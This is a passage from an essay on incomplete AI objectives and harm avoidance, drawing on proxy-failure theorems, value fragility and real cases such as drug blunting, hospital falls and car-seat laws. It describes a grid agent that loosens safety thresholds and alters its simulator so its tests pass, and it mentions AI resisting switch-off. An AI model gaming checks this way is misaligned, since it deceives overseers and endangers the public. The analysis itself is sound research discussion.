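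The minimum on beauty limits the damage. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would push it there to gain another 0.07 units of happiness, and the value of the world would be about −5.7. A similar minimum would help in the care example. If the man's other three goods could not fall below 3 each, he would end up with 8.5 units of safety and a total of 17.5, slightly more than he started with. But somebody has to identify a good before they can guarantee a minimum amount of it.

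Neth also objects that compactness rules out any value function that limits how bad things can get. He rescales the total of happiness and beauty to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of any two states. The agent acts as before and people dislike the results just as much, yet compactness now fails, because every feasible state has a value of at least 0 and the set of feasible states is unbounded. A condition that can hold for one person and fail for another with the same ranking is a poor account of when proxies fail. However, the proof of Theorem 2 works one level at a time, and it still holds for Neth's rescaled function at every level above 0. His objection therefore weakens the condition as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state it more than it weakens the mechanism.

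Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires that in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted good is above its minimum. This requirement is weak, and it holds in his example from both starting points. When it holds, Theorem 1 implies that an agent with an incomplete objective can't end in one of those states.

Actual Balance requires that some omitted good is above its minimum now, and that every possible state with that good at its minimum is worse than the present one. When both are true, the agent will inevitably leave people worse off than it found them. The condition holds if the present has 3 units each of happiness and beauty, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails if the present has 2 of each. Neth finds the condition plausible because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded, and he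 compares the condition to the advice not to pull down a fence before learning why it is there.

The care example shows that Actual Balance is stronger than necessary. Without any closeness, the man could still have 5.8 units of each of the other goods, for a total of 17.3, which is more than his original 17. The same is true of autonomy and challenge, so the condition fails, but the service still reduces his total to 10. Since all the omitted goods reach their minimum together, it would be enough to require that every state with all of them at their minimum is worse than the present.

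Whether a better objective is worth the effort depends on the size of the loss. Neth measures the loss as the value of the best possible state minus the value of the state the proxy leads to, which for the man is 20 − 10 = 10. If learning what he values and acting on all of it uses up less than 10 units of value, the service should do that instead. These results concern the state the agent finally reaches, not how soon it gets there. An incomplete objective can do good for years before then, as the first 3 units of safety did.

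### How much a safe objective must contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* comes to a similar conclusion without a shared budget, by analysing how much information about people's preferences a safe objective needs. It defines catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the value of acting with no knowledge of the world or of what people want. For example, a robot running an untrained neural network would fall over, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value of a very capable agent pursuing an arbitrary objective, which would probably rearrange the world into something nobody wants. An outcome is catastrophic if its value is below a threshold set between these baselines, so only a competent agent is likely to cause a catastrophe.

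The paper's example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The company scores it on the number of outages and whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The company could patch this failure once it knew about it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

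The theorem multiplies two factors to get a lower bound on the information. One grows with the difficulty of picking out a safe outcome from all the others. The other is 1 divided by the best average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one specific outcome. The second factor matters because the designer fixes the objective before the agent has learned about the world, so the designer can't know which outcomes will be attainable and needs a long list of safe ones. The paper suggests that a single outcome, as a full record of everything the software will encounter, might take terabytes to specify, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

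The size of the bound depends heavily on the numbers we put in. The paper scores outcomes from −1 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 for the arbitrary objective and a one-in-a-billion chance of attaining any given outcome, the formula gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is smaller than many film files. The bound is astronomical only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or specific outcomes are far harder to attain. That may well be true when an outcome is a complete record of the future, but it is an assumption about the world that doesn't follow from the theorem.

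The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People's values have much more structure, so anyone who knows that a burning school is bad can guess that a burning hospital is bad too. A second version of the theorem groups similar outcomes and lets the agent generalise perfectly within each group. The paper argues that this may help very little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances and so the designer still needs a long list of groups. It leaves more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

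### Is value fragile?

Long before these theorems, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued informally for something stronger. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that any future not shaped by goals that reliably inherit the detail of human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". To support this, he imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another values the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose loss would be this bad, but he doesn't claim this of every value.

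Yudkowsky expects readers to protest that such an intelligent mind would notice its mistake. He answers that human boredom is a particular product of evolution, and that most possible agents would explore only as much as was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. These cases are persuasive as examples of what one omission could do, but they don't show how likely such an omission is. Yudkowsky himself says that the full defence rests on many of his other essays.

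In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to separate what is plausible about value fragility from what isn't. He takes the term to mean that if two agents have slightly different values, a future optimised very intensely for one will be poor by the other's standards. He treats this as a separate question from whether people would agree after enough reflection. People might all end up with the same values even if small differences would be disastrous, or they might keep their differences and find that these matter little. When he tries to picture the best future by various other people's standards, he wouldn't be surprised to find it pretty great by his own.

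Carlsmith also thinks that the usual example, a machine that wants only paper clips, makes fragility look more certain than it is. Paper clips are so far from human values that even a mild effort to make them produces little that people care about. He contrasts this with an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. With mild optimisation, it might behave much as people would wish. Its behaviour would differ from what they want only if it optimised hard enough, and how hard is an open question. Advanced agents might not optimise that hard, because an AI might get 99 per cent of what it wants from a small amount of resources and have little reason to seize the rest.

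A little concern for other people's values may also do a lot to protect them, especially if those values take few resources to satisfy. *On the fragility of values* makes the related suggestion that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out in full, but fragile while they are still being defined. The care budget only partly supports this. If the service counts each of the man's other goods at a tenth of the value of safety, he ends with 12.8 units in total instead of 10, which saves less than a third of the 10 units he would have lost. If it counts them at half the value of safety, he ends with 18.9, which saves almost nine tenths. On other frontiers, wrong exchange rates can do far more harm.

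One of Carlsmith's exceptions to fragility applies directly to objectives about harm. Some people mainly value the absence of something, such as suffering. A great many possible worlds contain no suffering, including worlds of paper clips, staples or bare rock, and by those values they are all comparatively fine. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering therefore has little to fear from an agent that ignores love and freedom, but everyone else has a lot to fear from an agent that cares only about preventing suffering, like the machine in Russell and Norvig's example.

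### Holding other goods still, and revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies, both of which assume diminishing returns. One is to make the agent leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If the objective also values the named attributes as people do, any gain in the agent's score is a real gain. Under this rule, the care service raises the man's safety from 2 to 5 and stops, because it has used up the budget and may not change the other attributes. If his original life had used the whole budget, the service could have done nothing for him, even if he had far too little safety. The rule is also hard to follow, because the agent has to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed. Impact penalties are meant to approximate the rule by discouraging change in general.

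The other remedy is to let people revise the objective at regular intervals, or switch the agent off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because in the worst case the agent wrecks an omitted good for a tiny gain in a named one before anybody can react. The only safe policy is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to their paper, explains that such an agent won't lower an omitted good for no purpose. It may still take resources from one, but it puts all of them into the named goods.

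With an efficient agent, people should name the attributes they currently care about most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by sensitivity, the value gained from spending a little more of the budget on an attribute. In the care example, the scarcest good is always the most sensitive. At the start that is safety, so an objective containing only safety was right at first but should have been changed once safety reached 5.

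If the objective includes the most sensitive attributes, small improvements in the agent's score also improve true value. People can repeat the process, as long as the agent changes the world slowly compared with how fast they react and doesn't stop them from changing its objective. The guarantee fails when the attributes just inside and just outside the objective are equally sensitive. Suppose the man had 2 units each of safety and autonomy, 8 of closeness and 5 of challenge. If the objective has room for only one good, neither safety nor autonomy is a safe choice, because the agent might take resources from the other.

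Combining the two remedies avoids this. At each revision, people name the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the agent changes only those two. Suppose the service has pushed safety to 9, leaving 2.5 of each of the other three goods, for a total of 16.5. People first name safety and closeness, and the agent trades one for the other until he has 6.6 of each, raising the total to 18.2. Trading safety for autonomy then gives 5 of each and a total of 19.1. Trading closeness for challenge brings all four goods to 5 and the total to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always approaches the best possible state, though it needs the strong assumptions of both remedies.

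Neth thinks it requires too much. To know which attributes are most and least sensitive, people would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, and they use proxies because they can't do that. The agent would also have to keep unchanged things that nobody can measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives more reason for hope about revision in general. Its theorem applies only to objectives fixed in advance, and an agent that keeps learning what people want would need less information at the start. The paper leaves open when this would be enough to avert catastrophe. *Complexity of value*, a reference entry that Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, has a similar qualification, since the large amount of data it calls for is what an AI would need if the AI could not look at humans again.

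Neth suggests a more modest version that he calls "chill optimization". People pursue the best proxy they have, stop when things start getting worse, and then look for a better one. They need to know only whether life is improving, not by how much or which good is responsible. He admits that even this can be hard to tell, because the effects may come late or something unrelated may be the cause. He also acknowledges that an AI might resist being switched off.

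In the care example, the early losses are also small. The man's total peaks at 20 when his safety is 5, and is still 19.9 at 6 and 19.4 at 7. If his family notices only when his life has become one unit worse, they won't step in until his safety is about 7.5. By then, each further unit of safety takes away about two units of everything else.

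## Why goods and harms come together in human lives

The case against strong harm avoidance depends on how goods and harms are connected in people's lives. They are connected in at least four ways. The same bodily mechanism may produce both pain and pleasure. The same activity may bring both benefit and injury, as when walking strengthens a frail person but also puts them at risk of falling. Preventing a harm may use up money, time or space that a good needs. And some goods contain the possibility of a harm, as love contains the possibility of grief.

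The correlation ρ could be the same in all four cases, but we can't tell from ρ whether anyone could separate the good from the harm. A chemist might find a drug that relieves pain without dulling pleasure, but nobody could achieve something difficult without the possibility of failing.

### Drugs that dull both pain and pleasure

Paracetamol (acetaminophen, or Tylenol) may ease hurt feelings as well as headaches. *Social pain*, a systematic review of treatments for the hurt of rejection and exclusion, reports that every paracetamol study it covered found this effect. In one study, people who took 1000 mg a day reported a slow decline in hurt feelings that became significant on the ninth day, while people on a placebo reported no change.

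In *Over-the-Counter Relief from Pains and Pleasures Alike* (2015), Durso, Luttrell and Way reported two experiments on whether paracetamol also dulls pleasant feelings. In the first, about eighty students took either 1000 mg of paracetamol or a placebo, waited an hour, and rated forty photographs from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive). The photographs ranged from malnourished children crying to young children playing with cats, according to PsyPost's *Pain reliever acetaminophen may be diminishing your joy, study finds* (2015). The students then saw all the photographs again and rated the strength of their emotional reaction to each from 0 to 10.

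In a 2014 manuscript of the paper, students on the placebo gave the most unpleasant photographs an average rating of −3.74 and the most pleasant 3.21. Students on paracetamol gave them −3.25 and 2.58. The drug lowered the average unpleasantness rating by 0.49 points and the average pleasantness rating by 0.63, though these reductions are comparable only if a point means the same on both sides of the scale. A second experiment, with 85 students, had similar results. These students also judged how much blue each photograph contained, and the drug made no difference to those judgments. This suggests that it hadn't simply made people choose more moderate numbers for everything.

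*Tylenol Doesn't Really Blunt Your Emotions* (The Neurocritic, 2015) uses the paper's supplement to show that the results look weaker when each experiment is taken separately. In the second experiment, the average rating of the most pleasant photographs clearly fell, from 3.19 to 2.51. But the rating of the most unpleasant ones moved only from −3.74 to −3.39, and a drug with no effect would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. The students on paracetamol also rated neutral photographs slightly lower, which is odd for a drug that is supposed to dull only emotion. Some results also depend on which students the analysis includes. In the first experiment, the weaker emotional reaction to very pleasant photographs was just significant in the manuscript (p = 0.047) but not in the published supplement, which analysed three fewer students (p = 0.099).

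A commenter on that post, who had developed a method for judging whether results are likely to replicate, defended the decision to combine the experiments. He estimated that each had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a real effect, so one significant result and one failure is about what we should expect. Later work is mixed. In *A Social Analgesic?*, which Way co-wrote, people on paracetamol took less pleasure in reading about other people's good fortune, though they recognised about as well as the placebo group that those people were pleased. In *Electrocortical Effects of Acetaminophen during Emotional Picture Viewing*, Garrison, McDonald and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical responses to emotional pictures and to negative feedback. Contrary to their predictions, the drug did not change these responses. Such recordings don't measure the same thing as ratings,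 but the blunting is still far from established, and if it is real it is small. The students in the photograph experiments also weren't taking the drug for pain, so the experiments measured a possible harm without the benefit and don't show that someone with a headache should avoid paracetamol.

People who take antidepressants often report that their emotions are blunted. For *Emotional blunting with antidepressant treatments*, Goodwin, Price and colleagues surveyed 669 people in Canada, the United States and Britain who were taking a single antidepressant and whose depression was mild or in remission. Forty-six per cent reported emotional blunting, such as feeling numb or detached, or no longer caring about things they used to care about. Of those with blunting, 38 per cent rated its effect on their daily lives as positive, 37 per cent as negative and the rest as neutral, so people who report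 the same side effect can disagree about whether it is a harm. Those with more severe blunting, or more remaining symptoms of depression, tended to rate it less favourably.

Depression itself takes away pleasure, so antidepressants may not be the cause of emotional blunting. Goodwin and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the illness from those of the drugs by including 150 people who had recovered and stopped taking antidepressants. Blunted patients with equally low depression scores still scored higher on a blunting questionnaire, at 35 against 26. But only patients who had already reported blunting filled in the questionnaire, and the recovered group was not selected this way, so we would expect the patients to score higher whatever caused their blunting. Two of the four authors worked for Servier, a drug company. *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, a recent review,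 gives typical prevalence estimates of about 40 to over 60 per cent, and warns that surveys may overstate the problem because people who have it are more likely to take part.

Goodwin and colleagues suggested that a better test would be to give antidepressants to people who had never been depressed. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (Langley, Armand and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment close to this. For about 26 days, 32 healthy volunteers took escitalopram, a common antidepressant, and 34 took a placebo. They then did many tests, including two in which they learned from rewards which options to choose. In one, the better option changed partway through. The groups did not differ on the usual measures, such as the number of errors, but a statistical model of each choice indicated that past rewards and punishments influenced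 the escitalopram group less. In the other, a first choice usually led to one set of options and occasionally to another. After winning a reward by the unusual route, the escitalopram group repeated their first choice 81 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the placebo group. The groups did not differ significantly in memory, attention, moral judgement or anything else the tests covered.

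Langley and colleagues think a weaker response to both reward and punishment may explain the blunting that patients describe. It would fit those reports well, but it was inferred from the volunteers' choices, and they did not report feeling numb. They may also have had some idea of what they were taking, since 53 per cent of the escitalopram group guessed that they had the drug, against 16 per cent of the placebo group. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, which seems to draw on the same volunteers, reports less learning from punishment. If the drug weakened the response to punishment more than the response to reward, it would already be separating harm from goods to some extent.

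Better drugs might well separate them further. In the survey by Goodwin and colleagues, most antidepressants had blunting rates between 43 and 56 per cent. Bupropion, which acts on chemical messengers other than serotonin, had a rate of 33 per cent, but only 40 people were taking it, too few for a firm comparison. *Optimizing the diagnosis and treatment of depression in primary care* reports that blunting improved quickly when patients took another drug, vortioxetine, but its evidence comes from everyday treatment, where patients may also improve for other reasons. A dentist's injection shows that separation is possible in principle, because it numbs a tooth by blocking the nerve in the jaw without affecting the patient's enjoyment of music.

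### Walking and falling

An elderly hospital patient who never leaves his bed can't fall in the corridor, but he loses the strength he needs to go home. KFF Health News' *‘Fear Of Falling’* recounts that in 2008 Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, stopped paying hospitals extra to treat injuries from falls on their wards. Later rules cut payments by 1 per cent to the quarter of hospitals with the highest rates of falls and other hospital-acquired conditions. Because there is always a worst quarter, this pressure doesn't ease even if every hospital becomes safer. Hospitals must report falls but don't usually record how often patients get up, so mobility is an omitted good, like closeness in the care example.

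In 2017, the physicians Matthew Growdon, Ron Shorr and Sharon Inouye argued in a medical journal that efforts to prevent falls were harming patients by keeping them still. Hebrew SeniorLife's *Limiting Patient Mobility in Hospitals May Do More Harm than Good* summarises their argument, which draws on earlier studies. *Nursing care for hospitalized older adults*, a review of nursing research, concludes that restricting movement gives some protection against falls but can lead to physical decline, longer stays and more readmissions. KFF Health News describes one patient, Dorothy Twigg, who was in her eighties and lived on her own until a dizzy spell. After three days in a hospital bed, she needed three months of rehabilitation before she could walk and look after herself again. This happened at least five times in two years, so she spent about fifteen months in rehabilitation.

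The statistics that usually accompany such stories are less conclusive than they look. One study found that patients aged 65 and over spent 83 per cent of their hospital stay in bed, although all of them had been able to walk in the two weeks before admission. Researchers collected those data in 2006 and 2007, before the first penalties took effect, so the penalties can't explain the time in bed. A third of patients aged 70 and over leave hospital more disabled than when they arrived, but some of that disability must come from the illness that brought them there. Patients also stay in bed because they are in pain, have drips and catheters attached, don't want to bother the nurses, or feel embarrassed to walk about in a flimsy gown.

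Evidence about the penalties themselves comes mainly from nurses. Barbara King, a nursing researcher, studied how nurses responded to the pressure for zero falls after 2008. She found that some became fearful and, after a fall, stopped letting patients move on their own. *Safe Mobility in Hospitalised Older Adults* describes strict "zero falls" goals as having the same effect. A vice president of the American Hospital Association accepted that immobility was a possible unintended consequence, but told KFF Health News that she wasn't hearing this from hospitals and that they were getting people up and moving. There is good reason to think needless bed rest harms older patients, but there is much less evidence of how much the payment rules increased it.

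The conflict between safety and mobility also depends on the period over which we count falls. Staying in bed makes a patient safer during a single night shift, but it weakens their muscles, which makes falls and injuries more likely over the following year. An agent that minimised falls over several years might therefore encourage patients to walk. Someone who cares only about suffering, and values independence as a way to prevent it, might do the same.

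Hospitals can reduce the conflict by having somebody walk with the patient. *A systematic review and meta‐analysis* of hospital walking programmes identified four studies that counted falls. Two found no difference between patients in the programme and those outside it, and in the other two, only patients outside the programme fell. According to the review, more studies are needed before anyone concludes that walking programmes prevent falls, but these results don't suggest that the programmes cause more of them. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* notes that Growdon and his colleagues called the choice between preventing falls and promoting mobility a false one. The solution depends more on staff than on machinery. Bed alarms, which sound when a patient tries to get up, don't prevent falls, according to research cited by KFF Health News, partly because busy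 nurses can't always arrive in time.

### Room for a third child

Preventing a harm can also destroy a good that plays no part in causing it. US states began requiring child car seats in 1977, at first usually for children aged one to three. By 2020, the median age at which states let children use an ordinary seat belt was eight. Many cars can't fit three child seats in the back, so parents with two young children may need a larger car before they can have a third child.

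Nickerson and Solomon (2020), in *Car Seats as Contraception*, used census data from 1973 to 2017 to estimate how many births these laws prevented. They compared families with children of the same ages under different laws. Two children aged four and six, for example, would both need car seats in some states and years but not in others. In the sample, a woman aged 18 to 35 with two children had a 9.36 per cent chance of giving birth in a given year. If both children had to use car seats, her chance was 0.73 percentage points lower, a drop of about 8 per cent. Some of these women had a third child later, once the others had outgrown their seats, but Nickerson and Solomon estimate that about 71 per cent of the reduction was permanent, or roughly 8,000 births for 2017 alone.

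Nickerson and Solomon also estimate that the laws prevented 57 deaths of children in car crashes that year, or 140 on the most favourable estimate. That is about 140 births forgone for each death prevented, or 57 if the higher figure is right. These ratios are penalty weights, because a legislator who accepted the figures and counted only deaths and births could support the laws only by valuing one prevented death more than 57 to 140 births. They doubt that anyone chose such a weight deliberately. The US road safety regulator is responsible for reducing crash deaths, but no equivalent agency is responsible for increasing births. A child's death in a crash is also dramatic, whereas hardly anyone notices when a couple decides not to have another baby.

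*Do Car Seat Mandates Reduce the Number of Children Families Have?* (2020) gives reasons for scepticism about Nickerson and Solomon's study, which is correlational and has to control for many variables. They have some good answers. They find no significant effect on births when only one child needs a car seat, or in households without a car. The effect is also concentrated in homes with an adult man, where both front seats are more likely to be occupied. But it is larger in higher-income households, which fits less well because they can more easily afford a minivan. Nickerson and Solomon suggest that richer parents may obey the law more often, or that the objection to a larger car isn't only financial. The Institute for Family Studies' *This Item in Your Back Seat Might Reduce the Number of Kids* advised readers to wait for publication and for others to confirm the result. The study has since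 been published as *Car Seats as Contraception* (Nickerson and Solomon, 2024), with the same headline figures, but this is not independent confirmation.

The number of deaths prevented is even less certain. In most versions of their analysis, Nickerson and Solomon can't rule out that the laws saved no lives. An earlier analysis of fatal crashes by the economists Lauren Jones and Nicolas Ziebarth was slightly more favourable. Jones told Ohio State University that the laws had probably reduced deaths, but less than most parents would assume. Neither comparison includes non-fatal injuries. If car seats prevent many of those, the ratio understates the good the laws do.

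There is also a moral objection to dividing births by deaths. The Institute for Family Studies' writer would much rather decide against another child than see one of his own die, and most parents would surely agree. A child who dies loses a life that has already begun. When a couple doesn't conceive, the only loss is to parents who wanted a larger family, unless one thinks that additional happy lives make the world better in themselves. So the ratio can't show that the laws are wrong, but it does show how many births can be lost when the only objective is to prevent deaths.

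This connection is easy to break, at least physically. Manufacturers could make narrower car seats so that three fit across an ordinary car, and states could lower the age limit. Nickerson and Solomon cite research that found car seats generally no better than seat belts at preventing death or serious injury in children over two. If that is right, lowering the limit from eight to four would make children only slightly less safe. They estimate that the change would also lead the average woman to have 0.0076 more children, about one extra child for every 130 women.

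### Goods that contain the possibility of harm

In 1972, Robert Perske, who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, published an article on what he called the dignity of risk. He had visited Scandinavian services that let such people take more of the ordinary risks of adult life. He argued that carers who shield people from every risk also deny them the experiences through which others grow up, and insult them by treating them as unable to cope. He did not claim that accidents are good for people. A woman who decides for herself which bus to take may get on the wrong one, and her carer can rule out that mistake only by making the decision for her.

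Finishing a difficult climb is an achievement partly because the climber might have had to turn back. A cable car to the summit provides the view without the achievement. Love gives a person a stake in someone else's life, so the other's death or departure is a loss. These goods require only that the harm be possible. Many climbers reach the top at the first attempt, and some people die without losing anyone they love.

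An agent that plans ahead has to count risks, so its objective can treat the possibility of harm as a harm. Suppose a friendship would bring 10 units of goods and have a one in ten chance of ending in 20 units of grief. Its expected harm is 2 units, so an agent with a penalty weight above 5 would prevent the friendship. Under lexical priority, the agent would prevent it however small the chance of grief, if solitude carried no harm of its own.

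Technology can make these harms rarer and less severe. A rope lets a climber fail without dying, and a phone makes getting on the wrong bus less frightening. But the possibility of failing or choosing badly can't disappear while the good remains. This connection is stricter for some goods than for others. Someone choosing between two equally good flavours of ice cream can't make a mistake, so only choices with something at stake require the possibility of a bad one. Loving someone means that losing them would be a loss, but it is less clear that the loss has to hurt as much as it does.

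Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013) surveyed nearly 400 American adults for *Some Key Differences between a Happy Life and a Meaningful Life*. Happiness and meaning mostly went together. But among equally happy people, those with more worry, stress and anxiety tended to rate their lives as more meaningful. Among people who found their lives equally meaningful, those with more stress were less happy. One explanation is that raising children or caring about a cause brings both worry and meaning.

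The survey can't establish this, since it relies on people's own ratings and only shows which answers go together. The pattern could also come from comparing people at equal happiness, even if stress adds nothing to meaning and the two have no common cause. If two people are equally happy but one has far more stress, something in the stressed person's life is probably making up for it, and meaning is a likely candidate. At most, the survey is consistent with the idea that a life with less worry might also have less meaning.

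### Harms that cost little to remove

Some of the worst harms in history gave people nothing they valued. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and nobody had to give up friendship, adventure or freedom to be rid of it. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The vaccine left a scar and a sore arm, and killed about one in a million people who received it for the first time. Once the disease was gone, countries could stop routine vaccination and avoid these harms too.

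Smallpox spreads from person to person, so keeping everyone apart would have stopped it, as vaccination did, but would also have destroyed much of what makes life worth living. Without a vaccine, human contact and infection are correlated, and someone who saw only the options available then might have concluded that a sociable life must include smallpox. The vaccine, like the safer playground surface, added a new option, which was contact without infection.

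Removing pain altogether is dangerous because pain also prevents injury. In 2006, Cox, Reimann and colleagues described six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain, and traced the condition to a gene that nerves need to send pain signals. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them. The researchers had first heard of a boy who earned money by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before his fourteenth birthday after jumping from a roof while playing with friends.

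Habib and colleagues (2019) described a much happier case. A Scottish woman in her sixties needed almost no pain relief after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She had felt little pain throughout her life, and scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. The researchers found two genetic variants, which appear to reduce the activity of an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She had a family and a career, and had not realised until late in life that she was unusual.

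Her condition had drawbacks. She often burned or cut herself without noticing, had advanced arthritis in a hip that had never hurt, and reported memory lapses. She is also only one person, and doctors noticed her because she was doing well. Anyone with the same variants who had died young of an unnoticed injury would have been much harder to find. Researchers also haven't managed to reproduce her condition with a pill. In 2012, Huggins and colleagues gave people with painful knees a drug that blocks the same enzyme. It raised their anandamide levels but relieved their pain no better than a placebo. Still, her life is direct evidence against the claim that a person needs ordinary amounts of pain and anxiety in order to love people, work and enjoy things.

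The philosopher David Pearce wants everyone to go further than this. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposes that people use genetic engineering and other technology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He wants to replace it with gradients of well-being, in which a person's mood would still rise and fall with events, but its lowest point would be above what we now count as neutral. Touching a hot stove would make someone much less happy for a moment, so they would pull their hand away. He does not want everyone to be uniformly blissful, because people who felt the same whatever happened would have no reason to avoid danger or to prefer one thing to another.

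Pearce's proposal, if it is possible, would keep the warning and change only how it feels. The Pakistani children are no argument against it, because they lacked the warning as well as the pain. Whether a milder signal would work as well is an open question about biology. Pain is hard to ignore, and a person who is already very happy might not hurry to put out a fire just to feel even happier. The Scottish woman's burns suggest that her signals were too weak, but they don't show that every pleasant signal would be.

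*Serious Stories* (Yudkowsky, 2009) approaches the question through fiction. Writers learn that stories need conflict, so a world in which nothing ever goes wrong would contain no stories worth reading. Yudkowsky worries that it might also contain no lives worth living. He would happily do without the suffering that merely grinds people down or breaks them, but he doubts that all suffering should be removed, including the sorrow of losing something one cares about.

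Pearce has a reasonable reply to the point about fiction. Readers enjoy shipwrecks they would hate to be in, so what makes a good story is weak evidence about what makes a good life. People on gradients of well-being could still struggle, fail and be disappointed, because some outcomes would matter to them more than others. The harder case is a father whose child has died. Under Pearce's proposal, he would know exactly what he had lost, would have done anything to prevent it, and would still feel better than most people now feel on an ordinary day. Those who think grief is bad only because of how it feels should welcome this. Others think a father who feels well after such a loss has not fully taken in the death, or did not love the child in the way they value. They believe some suffering is part of the good itself, so no drug or gene could remove it without removing some of the love.

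## How the definition of harm decides what is sacrificed

An instruction to avoid harm is incomplete until somebody chooses a baseline to compare outcomes with, and that choice changes what an agent gives up. A playground council can measure harm by counting injuries, because a child who breaks a wrist on a climbing frame would otherwise have gone home unhurt. A doctor can't measure harm by counting deaths, because a patient who dies after a treatment might have died without it, so whether the doctor harmed him depends on the baseline.

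### A risky cure and three baselines

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom then die. A risky cure saves 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Either way, 20 patients in a hundred die. In their model, three independent traits determine each patient's outcome: whether they would recover untreated, whether the gentle treatment works on them, and whether they are allergic to the risky cure. We can use these figures to calculate how many deaths per hundred patients count as harm under each baseline.

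| Doctor's choice | Deaths | Harm, compared with the patient on arrival | Harm, compared with no treatment | Harm, compared with the best option for that patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 50 | 0 | 46 |
| Gentle treatment | 20 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Risky cure | 20 | 20 | 10 | 16 |

If the baseline is the patient's state before the doctor acted, every death is a harm, because every patient is alive on arrival. This baseline rightly counts deaths from neglect, but it treats a death caused by the disease the same as one caused by the drug. It also gives no credit for improvement, and a patient who arrives and leaves with the same limp counts as unharmed. An agent that used this baseline would try to keep everything as it was, no matter who was changing it or why.

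If the baseline is what would have happened had the doctor done nothing, only the risky cure does harm. It kills 20 patients, 10 of whom would have recovered without treatment. Doing nothing always counts as zero harm. So if the hospital runs out of the gentle treatment, an agent that minimises harm by this baseline treats nobody, and 50 patients die instead of 20.

Under the strictest baseline, a death is a harm if any available option would have saved that patient. Only four patients in a hundred would die whatever the doctor did, so most deaths count as harms. The doctor could reduce the harm to zero only by finding out each patient's traits and choosing the treatment accordingly. The amount of harm also depends on which options exist. By this standard, the gentle treatment harmed nobody before anyone invented the risky cure. It now harms 16 in a hundred, although it works as well as it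 did before.

### Causing harm and allowing it

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics combines two of these baselines. It forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Under the ban on injury alone, a robot could do nothing while someone drowned beside it. The inaction clause makes the robot answerable for every harm it could have prevented, whatever the source. That includes harm from smoking, riding motorcycles and falling in love with the wrong person, and a more capable robot can prevent more of it. The clause sets no point at which the robot has done enough and must leave people alone.

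Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" (1947) shows problems both with requiring robots to prevent harm and with dropping that requirement. Researchers need to work in radiation that is safe for short periods, but their robots keep rushing in to drag them out. The company therefore builds some robots without the clause that forbids them to allow harm through inaction. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin points out that one of these robots could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then not catch it. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", from the same year, takes the duty to protect to an extreme. Its machines exist to serve people and guard them from harm, so they forbid dangerous sports and tools, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy.

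Everyday morality avoids both extremes by giving different people different duties. Richens and colleagues describe a bystander who doesn't treat a sick stranger and a doctor who withholds a treatment that clinical guidelines require. Both do nothing, but we would normally say that the doctor harmed the patient and the bystander only failed to help. Richens and colleagues represent this difference by making no treatment the bystander's default action and the treatment in the guidelines the doctor's. These defaults produce the ordinary judgement in both cases, but only because somebody has already decided what each person owed the patient.

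### Counterfactual harm

The definition that Richens and colleagues propose starts from what happened to a person and asks what would have happened to that same person under the default action:

harm = max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

If several things might have happened, the harm is the average of this quantity over all of them. Benefit is calculated the same way, with the two utilities swapped. Neither can be negative, so a patient the drug kills doesn't cancel out another it saves. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the risky cure has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. The gentle treatment has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no harm.

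Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which here is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them, and will accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To make it care, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm again with a weight of λ. They call the result the harm-penalised utility:

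V = U − λh

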